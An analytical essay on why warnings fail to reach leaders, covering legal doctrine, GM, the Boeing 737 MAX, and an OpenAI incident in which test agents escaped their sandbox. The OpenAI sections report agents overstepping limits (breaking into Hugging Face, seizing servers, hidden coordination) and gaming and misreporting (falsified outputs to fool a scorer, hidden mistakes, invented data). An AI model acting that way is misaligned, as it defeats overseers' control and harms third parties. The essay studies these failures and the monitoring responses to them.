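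Courts have two ways to limit the advantage of ignorance. One is the doctrine of willful blindness, under which a court can treat someone as knowing a fact that they deliberately avoided confirming. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that a willfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate action to avoid learning it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. An executive who never hears of a problem does not meet the first requirement, and one who suspects a problem but is slow to ask about it does not meet the second. The doctrine therefore seldom applies to leaders when bad news fails to reach them without anyone deliberately withholding it.

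The other is collective knowledge, which adds together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not file the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, because a company could otherwise escape its duties by dividing up its work. By that reasoning, GM knew by 2006 both that the switch slipped and that a slipped switch disabled the airbags.

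But the bank's crime also required willfulness, and the appeals court looked separately for evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. Later courts have mostly refused to infer an intent to deceive by combining facts that different employees knew innocently. A federal appeals court refused to do this in 2010, in a case against Science Applications International Corporation over false claims to the government. Collective knowledge is thus more useful for proving that a company failed to report than that it committed fraud. Directors have a separate duty to oversee their company, which became an issue after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

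### What legal privilege protects

When a company does investigate, legal privilege lets it withhold certain communications with its lawyers, and work done for them, from courts and regulators. The main case for companies is *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug company, had its lawyers question managers about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what employees at any level tell a company's lawyers, if their superiors have directed them to speak so that the company can get legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, so a regulator can ask engineers what they saw, but not what they told the lawyers about it.

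GM gave Valukas's report to Congress and the regulator. His team had not recorded its interviews, and GM refused to hand over the notes. In *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation*, Judge Jesse Furman (2015) ruled that GM could withhold them because legal advice was a primary purpose of the interviews, and it did not have to be the only one. A related rule protects material that lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, but not documents that the company would have created anyway. A routine incident log should therefore remain available to a court even if a lawyer later receives a copy.

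The usual defense of privilege is that people speak more freely to lawyers when courts cannot force them to disclose what they said. Without privilege, companies might investigate less and write less down, leaving outsiders no better off. Furman also pointed out that the injured people's lawyers could question the same witnesses and were receiving millions of pages of documents. Privilege did not stop GM from cooperating with prosecutors, who credited it with volunteering some privileged material.

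The argument is weaker for employees than for companies. Valukas's team told each witness that the privilege belonged to GM, which meant GM could later tell prosecutors what the witness had said. An employee who fears blame has little reason to be candid under that condition.

The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researchers Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied what privilege does to investigations in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They interviewed more than sixty people who deal with computer break-ins, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. A company that suffers a break-in often has its law firm hire the investigators, in the hope that privilege will cover their work. The interviewees described lawyers who:

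- told investigators not to recommend improvements in writing,
- limited direct contact between the investigators and the company's own staff,
- kept the findings from most of the people who ran the company's systems,
- and increasingly asked for no final report at all.

Lawyers also often refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing about the break-in. Each of these steps reduces the risk in a lawsuit but makes it harder for the company to learn why the break-in happened.

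The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist and of why lawyers adopt them, but weaker evidence of how common the practices are. They do not show whether companies investigated in this way suffer more break-ins afterwards.

### Investigations of the OpenAI incident

OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used a similar arrangement. In its August 2026 report, OpenAI describes "third-party experts retained to assist counsel," among them the security company CrowdStrike. This wording suggests OpenAI wanted the option of claiming privilege over some of the experts' work. Companies that expect lawsuits or official inquiries normally do this, and it is not a sign that OpenAI hid anything. OpenAI also avoided some of the practices that Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods criticized. It published a long report and says that outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped identify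 changes to its technology and procedures. But unless OpenAI releases what CrowdStrike wrote for OpenAI's lawyers, outsiders cannot check whether the public account omits anything important.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups that study dangerous AI behavior, also investigated, spending six days on site. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. The investigators took no payment. Their agreement covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. Almost all the data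 came from July 7 to 13. The two groups did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check its claims.

Within those limits, the investigators could examine concealment by the agents. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained deliberately falsified command outputs, though the ones they saw were tests that were easy to notice. The concealment was mostly aimed at fooling an automatic scorer and only rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people.

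The investigation could not test whether people at OpenAI concealed anything, because the early observations that did not reach those in charge date from May to July 6, before the period it covered. The only evidence that certain leaders did not know what the agents were doing is therefore OpenAI's own statement. The narrow scope is not evidence against that statement, because a six-day inquiry had to leave out a great deal and OpenAI disclosed the earlier events itself. METR and Redwood Research saw much less than Valukas, who had seventy days and 41 million documents, but they were more independent, since he worked for the company he was investigating.

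METR had asked for more than this soon after the incident became public. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to log cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would examine what the agents did and under what safeguards, whether particular training had caused the behavior, and whether the company's remedies would work. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested shorter ones first to establish the basic facts.

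Such an investigation would mainly explain why the models misbehaved. To find out why a warning didn't reach the company's leaders, investigators would also need the messages between employees and managers, and an agreement that lets them publish findings about people as well as models. Even then, the company could withhold what its staff had told its lawyers. GM gave up that protection for some documents when it faced criminal charges, and an AI developer could agree to do the same before an incident.

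## The Boeing 737 MAX and what the board and the regulator were not told

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals pushed the nose down. Boeing had told one part of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, how widely the software could act, but not the part that decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing's directors knew even less, because they had never arranged to receive reports on the safety of its planes. Valukas had cleared General Motors leaders who said they learned of the ignition switch defect too late, but a court ruled that shareholders could sue Boeing's directors for not having set up a way to find out about safety problems.

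### The software and the two crashes

To save fuel, Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous version, the 737 NG. Their size and position made the nose tend to rise in certain maneuvers. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS could push the nose down, then do so again after the pilots corrected it.

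Some engineers saw the weakness. Judge Morgan Zurn's 2021 Delaware ruling on the directors, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, recounts that engineers proposed a feature in 2013 that could have detected false readings. Managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. In late 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. Boeing's analysts found that a malfunction could be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond, but they assumed pilots would respond within four seconds and concluded that a dangerous outcome was almost inconceivable.

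Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, minutes after leaving Jakarta, with 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, with 157 on board. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after every other major regulator had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

### Which part of the regulator knew

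Two groups at the FAA needed to understand MCAS. One decided whether the plane met safety standards. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided what training pilots needed to move from the 737 NG to the 737 MAX. Boeing wanted this group to require no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours. Boeing estimated that simulator training would cost it $243.6 million.

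Boeing admitted the following events in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), under which prosecutors put off a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. In June 2015, Boeing employees told the Aircraft Evaluation Group that MCAS could act only during a high-speed, wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew maneuver that passenger flights do not normally make. Boeing then lowered MCAS's minimum operating speed from about Mach 0.6 to Mach 0.2, which let it act at nearly any speed the plane flew, including around takeoff and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff who judged airworthiness about this change but not the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which provisionally approved Level B training in August 2016.

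On November 15, 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, Mark Forkner, noticed MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told the two of them. A week later Forkner asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group to delete MCAS from its report on the plane, saying it operated outside normal flight, and he repeated the request in January. The group agreed and left MCAS out of its final report in July 2017, so the manuals for U.S. airlines omitted it as well. The group did not learn that MCAS could act at low speed until after the Lion Air crash.

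Until that day in the simulator, the two pilots responsible for telling the Aircraft Evaluation Group about the change did not know about it themselves. According to Boeing's admissions, they then withheld it on purpose. The FAA's airworthiness staff also knew about the change, but its training staff did not. If the two FAA groups had compared what Boeing had told them, they could have noticed the difference without Forkner's help.

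Delegation made the FAA more dependent on Boeing. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets certain Boeing employees check on its behalf that designs meet its rules. These employees work for both the FAA and Boeing, and Boeing pays them. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and states that Boeing had captured its regulator. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the report's five main factors. The committee's staff found that some employees with this authority knew of problems with the 737 MAX and did not tell the FAA, including one who raised concerns about MCAS inside Boeing in 2016.

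The FAA's own staff made the mistaken decision about training, so delegation does not explain it. They relied on Boeing's pilots to tell them what had changed. Taking work back from the company would not have solved this problem unless the agency could also check the facts itself.

### How much Boeing deliberately withheld

Investigators disagreed about how widespread the concealment was. Prosecutors attributed it to two technical pilots, and wrote that the misconduct was neither pervasive nor "facilitated by senior management." They pointed out that other Boeing employees had told FAA staff about the wider speed range, which would make little sense if the company had planned to hide it. The House committee's Democratic staff described a "culture of concealment" and blamed management for a lack of transparency.

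Prosecutors negotiated their account with Boeing, which had good reason to accept a version that blamed two employees below the executive level. Boeing's admission bound only the company, and Forkner never accepted that version. His lawyers said that he had not misled regulators, Deccan Herald reported, and a jury acquitted him of wire fraud in March 2022.

Boeing's handling of another warning device gives some support to the committee's wider claim. The 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing learned in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the planes, but according to Zurn it told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash more than a year later. The two pilots' wish to protect Level B training does not obviously explain why Boeing did not tell them sooner. Boeing gave Forkner's messages to prosecutors in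 February 2019 but not to the FAA until October, although its chief executive and general counsel had known about them since early that year.

### What the directors heard

Zurn was deciding whether the shareholders' lawsuit could go ahead, so she accepted their specific allegations as true and drew reasonable inferences in their favor. The allegations were never tested at trial. But the shareholders had already obtained more than 630,000 pages of Boeing's records, and Zurn found that the directors' own exhibits supported the allegations.

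Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk, mainly financial, and never discussed the 737 MAX's safety from the plane's development to its grounding. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings either. When the directors approved the 737 MAX in August 2011, nobody asked how larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. Boeing's Safety Review Board, made up of mid-level managers, considered employees' concerns but had no way to report them to the directors.

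In the summer of 2018, a senior manager at the 737 factory wrote to the head of the program that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing plane. He said he had seen the military shut down operations over less. The program head replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization." The directors never heard about this exchange. The warning was about conditions in the factory, so passing it on would probably not have exposed the flaw in MCAS.

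After the first crash, the directors received information mainly when the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, chose to send it:

| Date | What the directors heard or did |
|---|---|
| November 5, 2018 | A half-page email, a week after the crash, said the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS |
| November 13 | Muilenburg called a Wall Street Journal report that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS "categorically false" |
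| November 23 | An optional call, with no minutes; management's talking points explained MCAS and a planned software change but denied withholding anything |
| December 16–17 | The first regular meeting after the crash gave five minutes to a legal memo that covered it, among other matters |
| February 25, 2019 | The directors put off any investigation of their own, with no fixed date for starting one |
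| March 12 | Two days after the second crash, Muilenburg wrote that foreign regulators were grounding the plane because of "public/political pressure" |
| April 4 | The directors set up their first committee on airplane safety |

This was only partly a failure to pass information up. By mid-November the directors could read in the newspapers that MCAS might be dangerous and that pilots had not known about it. One director, Arthur Collins, forwarded Muilenburg a summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. The directors accepted Muilenburg's denial and had no other source inside Boeing to check it against.

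Management did not brief them on the most important figure. Soon after the first crash, the FAA estimated that the existing fleet would average one fatal MCAS crash every two to three years if Boeing did not change the software. Boeing's own analysis agreed. If such crashes happen at random, once every T years on average, the chance of at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−t/T).

The second crash came 132 days after the first. If crashes happened on average once every two to three years, the chance of another in that time was about 11 to 17 percent. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the fleet did not grow and that new instructions to pilots had no effect.

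Still, the FAA had the estimate and let the plane keep flying, so it is uncertain what the directors would have done if they had seen it. Muilenburg eventually acknowledged, with the benefit of hindsight, that better information would have supported grounding the fleet shortly after the first crash.

### The directors' duty to find out

Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have held since the *Caremark* case of 1996 that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee their company. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors set up no reporting system at all, or set one up and consciously ignored the information they received from it.

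The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened this duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no committee on food safety, no schedule for discussing it, and no rule that managers must report on it. Managers had given the board favorable news and left out the warnings. The court held that food safety was "mission critical" for an ice cream company, so the directors had to try to monitor it rather than leave it to management.

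Zurn found the same failings at Boeing. Its directors argued that they had tracked the plane's certification, visited the factories and discussed safety as part of the company's strategy. She answered that they had tracked certification for the sake of schedules and sales, and that meeting a regulator's requirements does not show that a board monitors safety. Directors may design the monitoring system to suit their business, but for the company's most important risks they need regular reports that management must send, including bad news.

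Such cases are still very hard to win, and Zurn repeated an earlier judge's description of this claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law." Shareholders must show that directors knew they were failing in their duty, not just that they were careless, and must allege specific facts to support this before the case can proceed. Zurn relied partly on an email that Collins sent on March 15, 2019, recommending that the board devote an entire meeting to quality. He recalled that another company's board, on which he had served with Boeing's lead director, David Calhoun, began every meeting with product safety. Zurn also cited interviews in which Calhoun falsely claimed that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the plane.

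But Collins also said in the email that he did not believe Boeing had a systemic quality problem. He wrote it after the second crash, so it is better evidence of what the directors had learned by March 2019 than of what they had known before October 2018. The directors settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported, so no court decided the question.

Directors breach the oversight duty if they knowingly make no attempt to set up a reporting system, even if they never suspected anything about a particular product. Willful blindness requires such a suspicion. But the oversight duty protects the company and its shareholders, and any damages go to the company rather than to people hurt by its products.

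Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, the executives who ran the company, without deciding whether they owed the same duty. In a January 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, Travis Laster, another judge of the same court, ruled that officers do owe it. They must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the part of the business they run, and report serious warning signs to their superiors or the board. The officers' duty may matter more for escalation than the directors' duty, because officers usually see a warning first. An executive who knowingly fails to report one could now be personally liable, though shareholders must still prove bad faith.

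### What Boeing changed and what the expert panel found

In August 2019 Boeing's directors made a safety committee permanent. In September they approved a Product and Services Safety organization to investigate anonymous concerns and complaints of undue pressure. This gave employees their first reporting line to the board. Boeing also had all its engineers report through the chief engineer instead of the business units, and tightened its rules on how technical pilots communicate with the FAA. In 2021 it appointed its first chief aerospace safety officer. Employees could report concerns through an internal system called Speak Up.

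The new structure did not guarantee that directors would use it. The temporary committee that preceded the permanent one held 18 fact-finding sessions in 2019, and its chairman was the only director present at more than half of them.

Congress ordered an outside review in 2020. The ODA Expert Review Panel, whose members came from the aviation industry and government, published its findings in February 2024. The panel studied seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, and held over 250 interviews and meetings with employees, according to NTD's *FAA Expert Panel Finds Boeing Safety Culture ‘Inadequate and Confusing’*. It found a "disconnect" on safety between senior management and the rest of the company. Employees it interviewed, including some who did delegated work for the FAA, doubted that the reporting systems protected them from retaliation. Koenig (2024) reported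 that frequent changes to safety training and procedures had also confused employees.

The findings on delegated work apply directly to the MCAS case. Boeing had reorganized how it managed the employees who did this work, which the panel considered an improvement. But managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide furloughs, according to pslhub's summary, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024). The panel's evidence is mostly about what employees believed, and does not show how many warnings failed to get through. But the research on employee silence suggests that even a mistaken fear of retaliation can keep people quiet.

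In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed only to Boeing.

Prosecutors decided in 2021 that Boeing did not need an independent monitor, partly because of its reforms. In May 2024 they concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement because its anti-fraud program was inadequate and, in particular, was not connected well enough to its safety and quality work. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), they agreed to drop the charge. In return Boeing would pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the victims' families, spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, and hire an independent compliance consultant. A federal judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

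In July 2026, after an eight-month review, the FAA restored Boeing's delegated authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). These certificates cover individual planes as they leave the factory and are separate from the approval of a new design, where the trouble with MCAS arose.

Two more versions of the 737 MAX were close to entering service by early December 2026. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026, *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*) expected the smallest, the Max 7, to begin commercial flights the following spring. Canada's regulator expected to approve the largest, the Max 10, within weeks (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*). In November, the FAA still had to complete an audit before Boeing could deliver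 planes from a new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). The Transportation Department's inspector general is examining how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers (German trade site airliners.de, *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*).

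## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and the early observations that did not reach those in charge

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of the tasks may be impossible. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. Between July 11 and 13, they used previously unknown software flaws and login credentials left exposed online to take control of parts of Hugging Face's systems.

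Boeing's directors had no regular way of hearing bad news about safety, but OpenAI had automated alarms, on-call staff and a written plan for AI safety incidents. People there saw agents misbehaving more than six weeks before the break-in. Almost everything public about what happened to those observations comes from OpenAI itself, mainly from its technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on August 26.

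### What people at OpenAI saw, and when

OpenAI kept many of its agents offline and apart from each other, but they could fetch software from a shared server inside the company. On May 12, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on that server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. OpenAI reports that around then "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and also noticed instances of forbidden internet access. The company has not said which team this was or whom the team told.

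On June 26, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the server. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the test and worked out that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get into the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, and the agents kept their access for another week.

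Late on July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the server. Responders opened a security incident on July 5 and found an unauthorized account and other signs of a takeover. They shut the server down, revoked the agents' credentials, built a replacement and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this work did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Rebuilding the server erased the board as a side effect.

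Testing resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet less than 48 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and they built a new message board later the same day. During the weeks when the first board existed, OpenAI had trained the agents that built the new one, and repairing the server did not change how the model behaved.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did | Where the chain broke |
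|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the board and forbidden internet access | No response that OpenAI has described | Interpreting or passing upward |
| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to the test and the board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue | Interpreting, then passing upward |
| July 5–6 | Leaders knew that something had taken over the server, but not about the board | They repaired the server and allowed testing to resume | Deciding, on incomplete information |
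| July 8–13 | Apparently nothing about the new board or the break-in | Nothing | Noticing |
| July 19–21 | Responders saw unusual use of the server's credentials | They stopped the test, told Hugging Face and made the incident public | It did not break |

The last row shows that OpenAI could move quickly. It told Hugging Face about a day after the July 19 alert, once the two companies had compared evidence. But the agents had set off that alert by turning back to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained control of a research cluster, and it had nothing to do with Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. During the cleanup on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

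### "Could" and "should"

In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In its blog post of the same date, it wrote that they "should have," which concedes that a person or procedure fell short, not just that there was an opportunity to respond earlier. In the post, OpenAI also listed weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs among the causes of the incident, while in the report it wrote more mildly that it was still examining the practices that shaped its response.

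The difference between "could" and "should" may just be loose editing between two long documents. By OpenAI's own account, though, "should" is the better word for June 27. The responders that day had established that agents in a test were attacking the network, so they did not need hindsight to see it, and the break-in at Hugging Face was still two weeks away. "Could" is fairer to the leaders who handled the July 5 outage, if nobody had told them about the board. Neither document identifies a rule that anyone broke.

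### Why the observations stalled

OpenAI's explanation is that the behavior did not fit its categories. It wrote in the technical report that agents can behave in new ways that "do not always fit neatly" into safety or security incidents. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior the developers did not intend, to its existing incident plan, which presumably lacked an adequate one. This explanation has the most direct support in the documents, but the documents are OpenAI's, and it also blames people least.

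Internet access from a test that is supposed to be offline is an ordinary security problem, so the team that saw it in May did not need a new category to report it. In July, responders may have relied too much on a familiar category because the damage to the server looked like a normal break-in. They cut off the intruder's access, closed the holes and told the software's maker. That might have been enough with a human intruder, but OpenAI started this one up again two days later.

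Another possibility is that researchers and security staff each had information the other lacked, as two groups at the FAA did about the 737 MAX. Some of OpenAI's remedies suggest this. It plans to specify which teams must take part in a response, and it says it may need expertise from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) describes a clash between the two fields over who decides whether AI is safe, but that is weak evidence about particular teams at one company.

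The people who answered a security alert knew about the message board on June 27, but eight days later the leaders in charge of incident response still did not. This is the most puzzling gap in the timeline, and the split between research and security also doesn't explain it. The information seems to have been lost between on-call staff and the people above them, or between one group of responders and the next. Having researchers and security staff work together would not necessarily have prevented that.

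Staff may also have seen models break rules so often, and so often without harm, that the message board seemed like another minor case. Models in training often find ways to score well without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI describes fighting it as a constant effort. In a separate post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI gave examples of overstepping that it judged to be low-severity. One model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried to get into some that belonged to other employees. Another issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill, but the command timed out.

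This would make the agents' misbehavior a routine signal in Vaughan's sense and explain how a correct diagnosis on June 27 could lead to no action. But this is an inference, because OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons. They may have had a better reason, such as believing that the agents could not get any further.

The evidence for release pressure comes from warnings that two employees sent to executives before the incident. No published document links a release date to the advice of June 27 or to the decision to restart testing on July 7. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, although agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The restart came one day after the repairs, which is equally consistent with hurry and with leaders sincerely believing they had fixed the problem. The messages that on-call staff sent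 on June 27 would probably be the best evidence for deciding between these explanations, but they are not public.

### The employees who wrote to top executives

One warning did reach OpenAI's top executives. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story of September 29, describes emails that two employees sent them months before the agents escaped. The Times saw the emails, in which the employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

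Unlike the observations of May and June, this warning failed at the decision step, the fourth in the reporting chain. A hotline or a clearer escalation rule would have helped little, because these employees had already reached the executives.

They also seem to have identified the right weakness. OpenAI has monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI wrote in August that these monitors were not running on the tests involved in the incident. It added that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

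Still, the fact that the warning turned out to be right is not enough to show that the executives acted unreasonably when they received it. The full emails are not public, and it is unclear whether the employees asked for a particular safeguard or how many other worries the executives were weighing that month. OpenAI says that before the incident it was already monitoring many of its large training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, so executives may have thought that the gap was closing. However, their reported answer was about the schedule, which does not suggest that they did.

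Little about OpenAI's reply is on the public record. According to an AI-generated summary in the Straits Times' copy of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the company said it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported issues. This general defense of its security doesn't explain the executives' answer to the emails.

In the same story, outside researchers said they had found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that some staff had raised concerns about security practices since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. That article followed OpenAI's disclosure in October that it had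 found a recording device in an executive conference room. Spying is a different problem from unsupervised agents, and most of these sources are anonymous. If the accounts are accurate, staff had some reason to think that raising a security problem would achieve nothing, which is one of the most common reasons people give for keeping quiet. Nobody has reported that this is why the May observation went no further.

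### The agents as witnesses

The agents saw far more than the staff did. Greenblatt and two investigators from METR estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. One called it "clearly unethical." Others argued against particular tactics, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. No agent in the examples OpenAI published tried to alert a person at the company.

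A small chance of an alert from each agent would have been enough. Suppose that each of the 500 or so agents that used the board without joining the attack had a 1 percent chance of telling a human, independently of the others. The chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.99.

The assumption of independence is even weaker for these agents than for people in an office, because the agents were copies of a few closely related models. If training had not led one of them to think of reporting, it had probably not led the others to either. Many of the 500 may also have stopped running before the attack began, and a report would have helped only if someone read it.

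OpenAI is changing its training to reward models for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and to make them distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. The changes it listed in August do not include training agents to report what other agents are doing. Such reports would include false alarms, but they would come from agents that are present at every step.

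### The new rules for escalation

OpenAI's August plans address the early signs from May, June and July that did not reach those in charge. Written severity levels will determine which kinds of behavior staff must escalate. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and getting around another company's security controls. The late May observation would have matched the first two, so under such a rule the team that made it would not have had to judge for itself whether it mattered.

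The company also plans to decide who may pause or end a test, isolate systems, impose other containment measures and approve a restart. It did not say in August which people or roles would have these powers. Who approves restarts deserves as much attention as who can stop a test, because the July repair failed when testing resumed. Someone who had to approve that restart would at least have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing on the server.

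The most concrete change is a time limit for responding to alerts. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, and OpenAI expects those people to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. A one-hour response would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines.

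Under this rule, OpenAI's responders must now show that continuing is safe. NASA placed the burden of proof the other way, requiring its engineers to show that flying was dangerous, which contributed to the loss of Challenger and Columbia. The rule would probably have stopped the test on June 27, because the responders had just confirmed the alert and could not have called it false.

That depends on which alerts the rule covers and how responders interpret "false positive." OpenAI describes the rule for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, but the June alert came from a conventional security tool. Responders could also dismiss a real alert in good faith and within the time limit if they count "the model is doing that thing models do" as an explanation.

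The number of alerts will also matter. The July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged one agent in 1,000, a test with 20,000 agents would produce 20 false alarms, each with its own half-hour deadline. At Three Mile Island, dozens of alarms were lit on an ordinary day, and operators got used to them. Responders who have paused expensive research for several false alarms in a month will feel some pressure to find a harmless explanation for the next one.

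OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm a day early should be discounted somewhat. During its review of past training and tests, the company tuned its monitors to catch the kinds of behavior seen in this incident, so the incident is an easy test for them. The claim also covers only the alarm, not the response to it, and the test had already continued after a tool raised an alarm on June 27 and people understood it.

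### The September disclosure process

OpenAI's next set of rules followed a different incident. On September 4, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had filled a disused German software wiki with posts, roughly 17,000 of them according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode to the public. Its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI denied to Gizmodo that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. If Reuters is right, news of the wiki reached OpenAI's leaders, but the company did not share it with the public. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report about the wiki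 but would not say when, according to Fortune (2026).

On September 16 OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misaligned behavior, along with six cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries telling itself to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
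- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code for exposed access keys and tried to use throwaway email accounts, then made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting sites, once in October and once in January, without asking the user.
- Agents in separate training tasks traded requests and answers through the shared software server.
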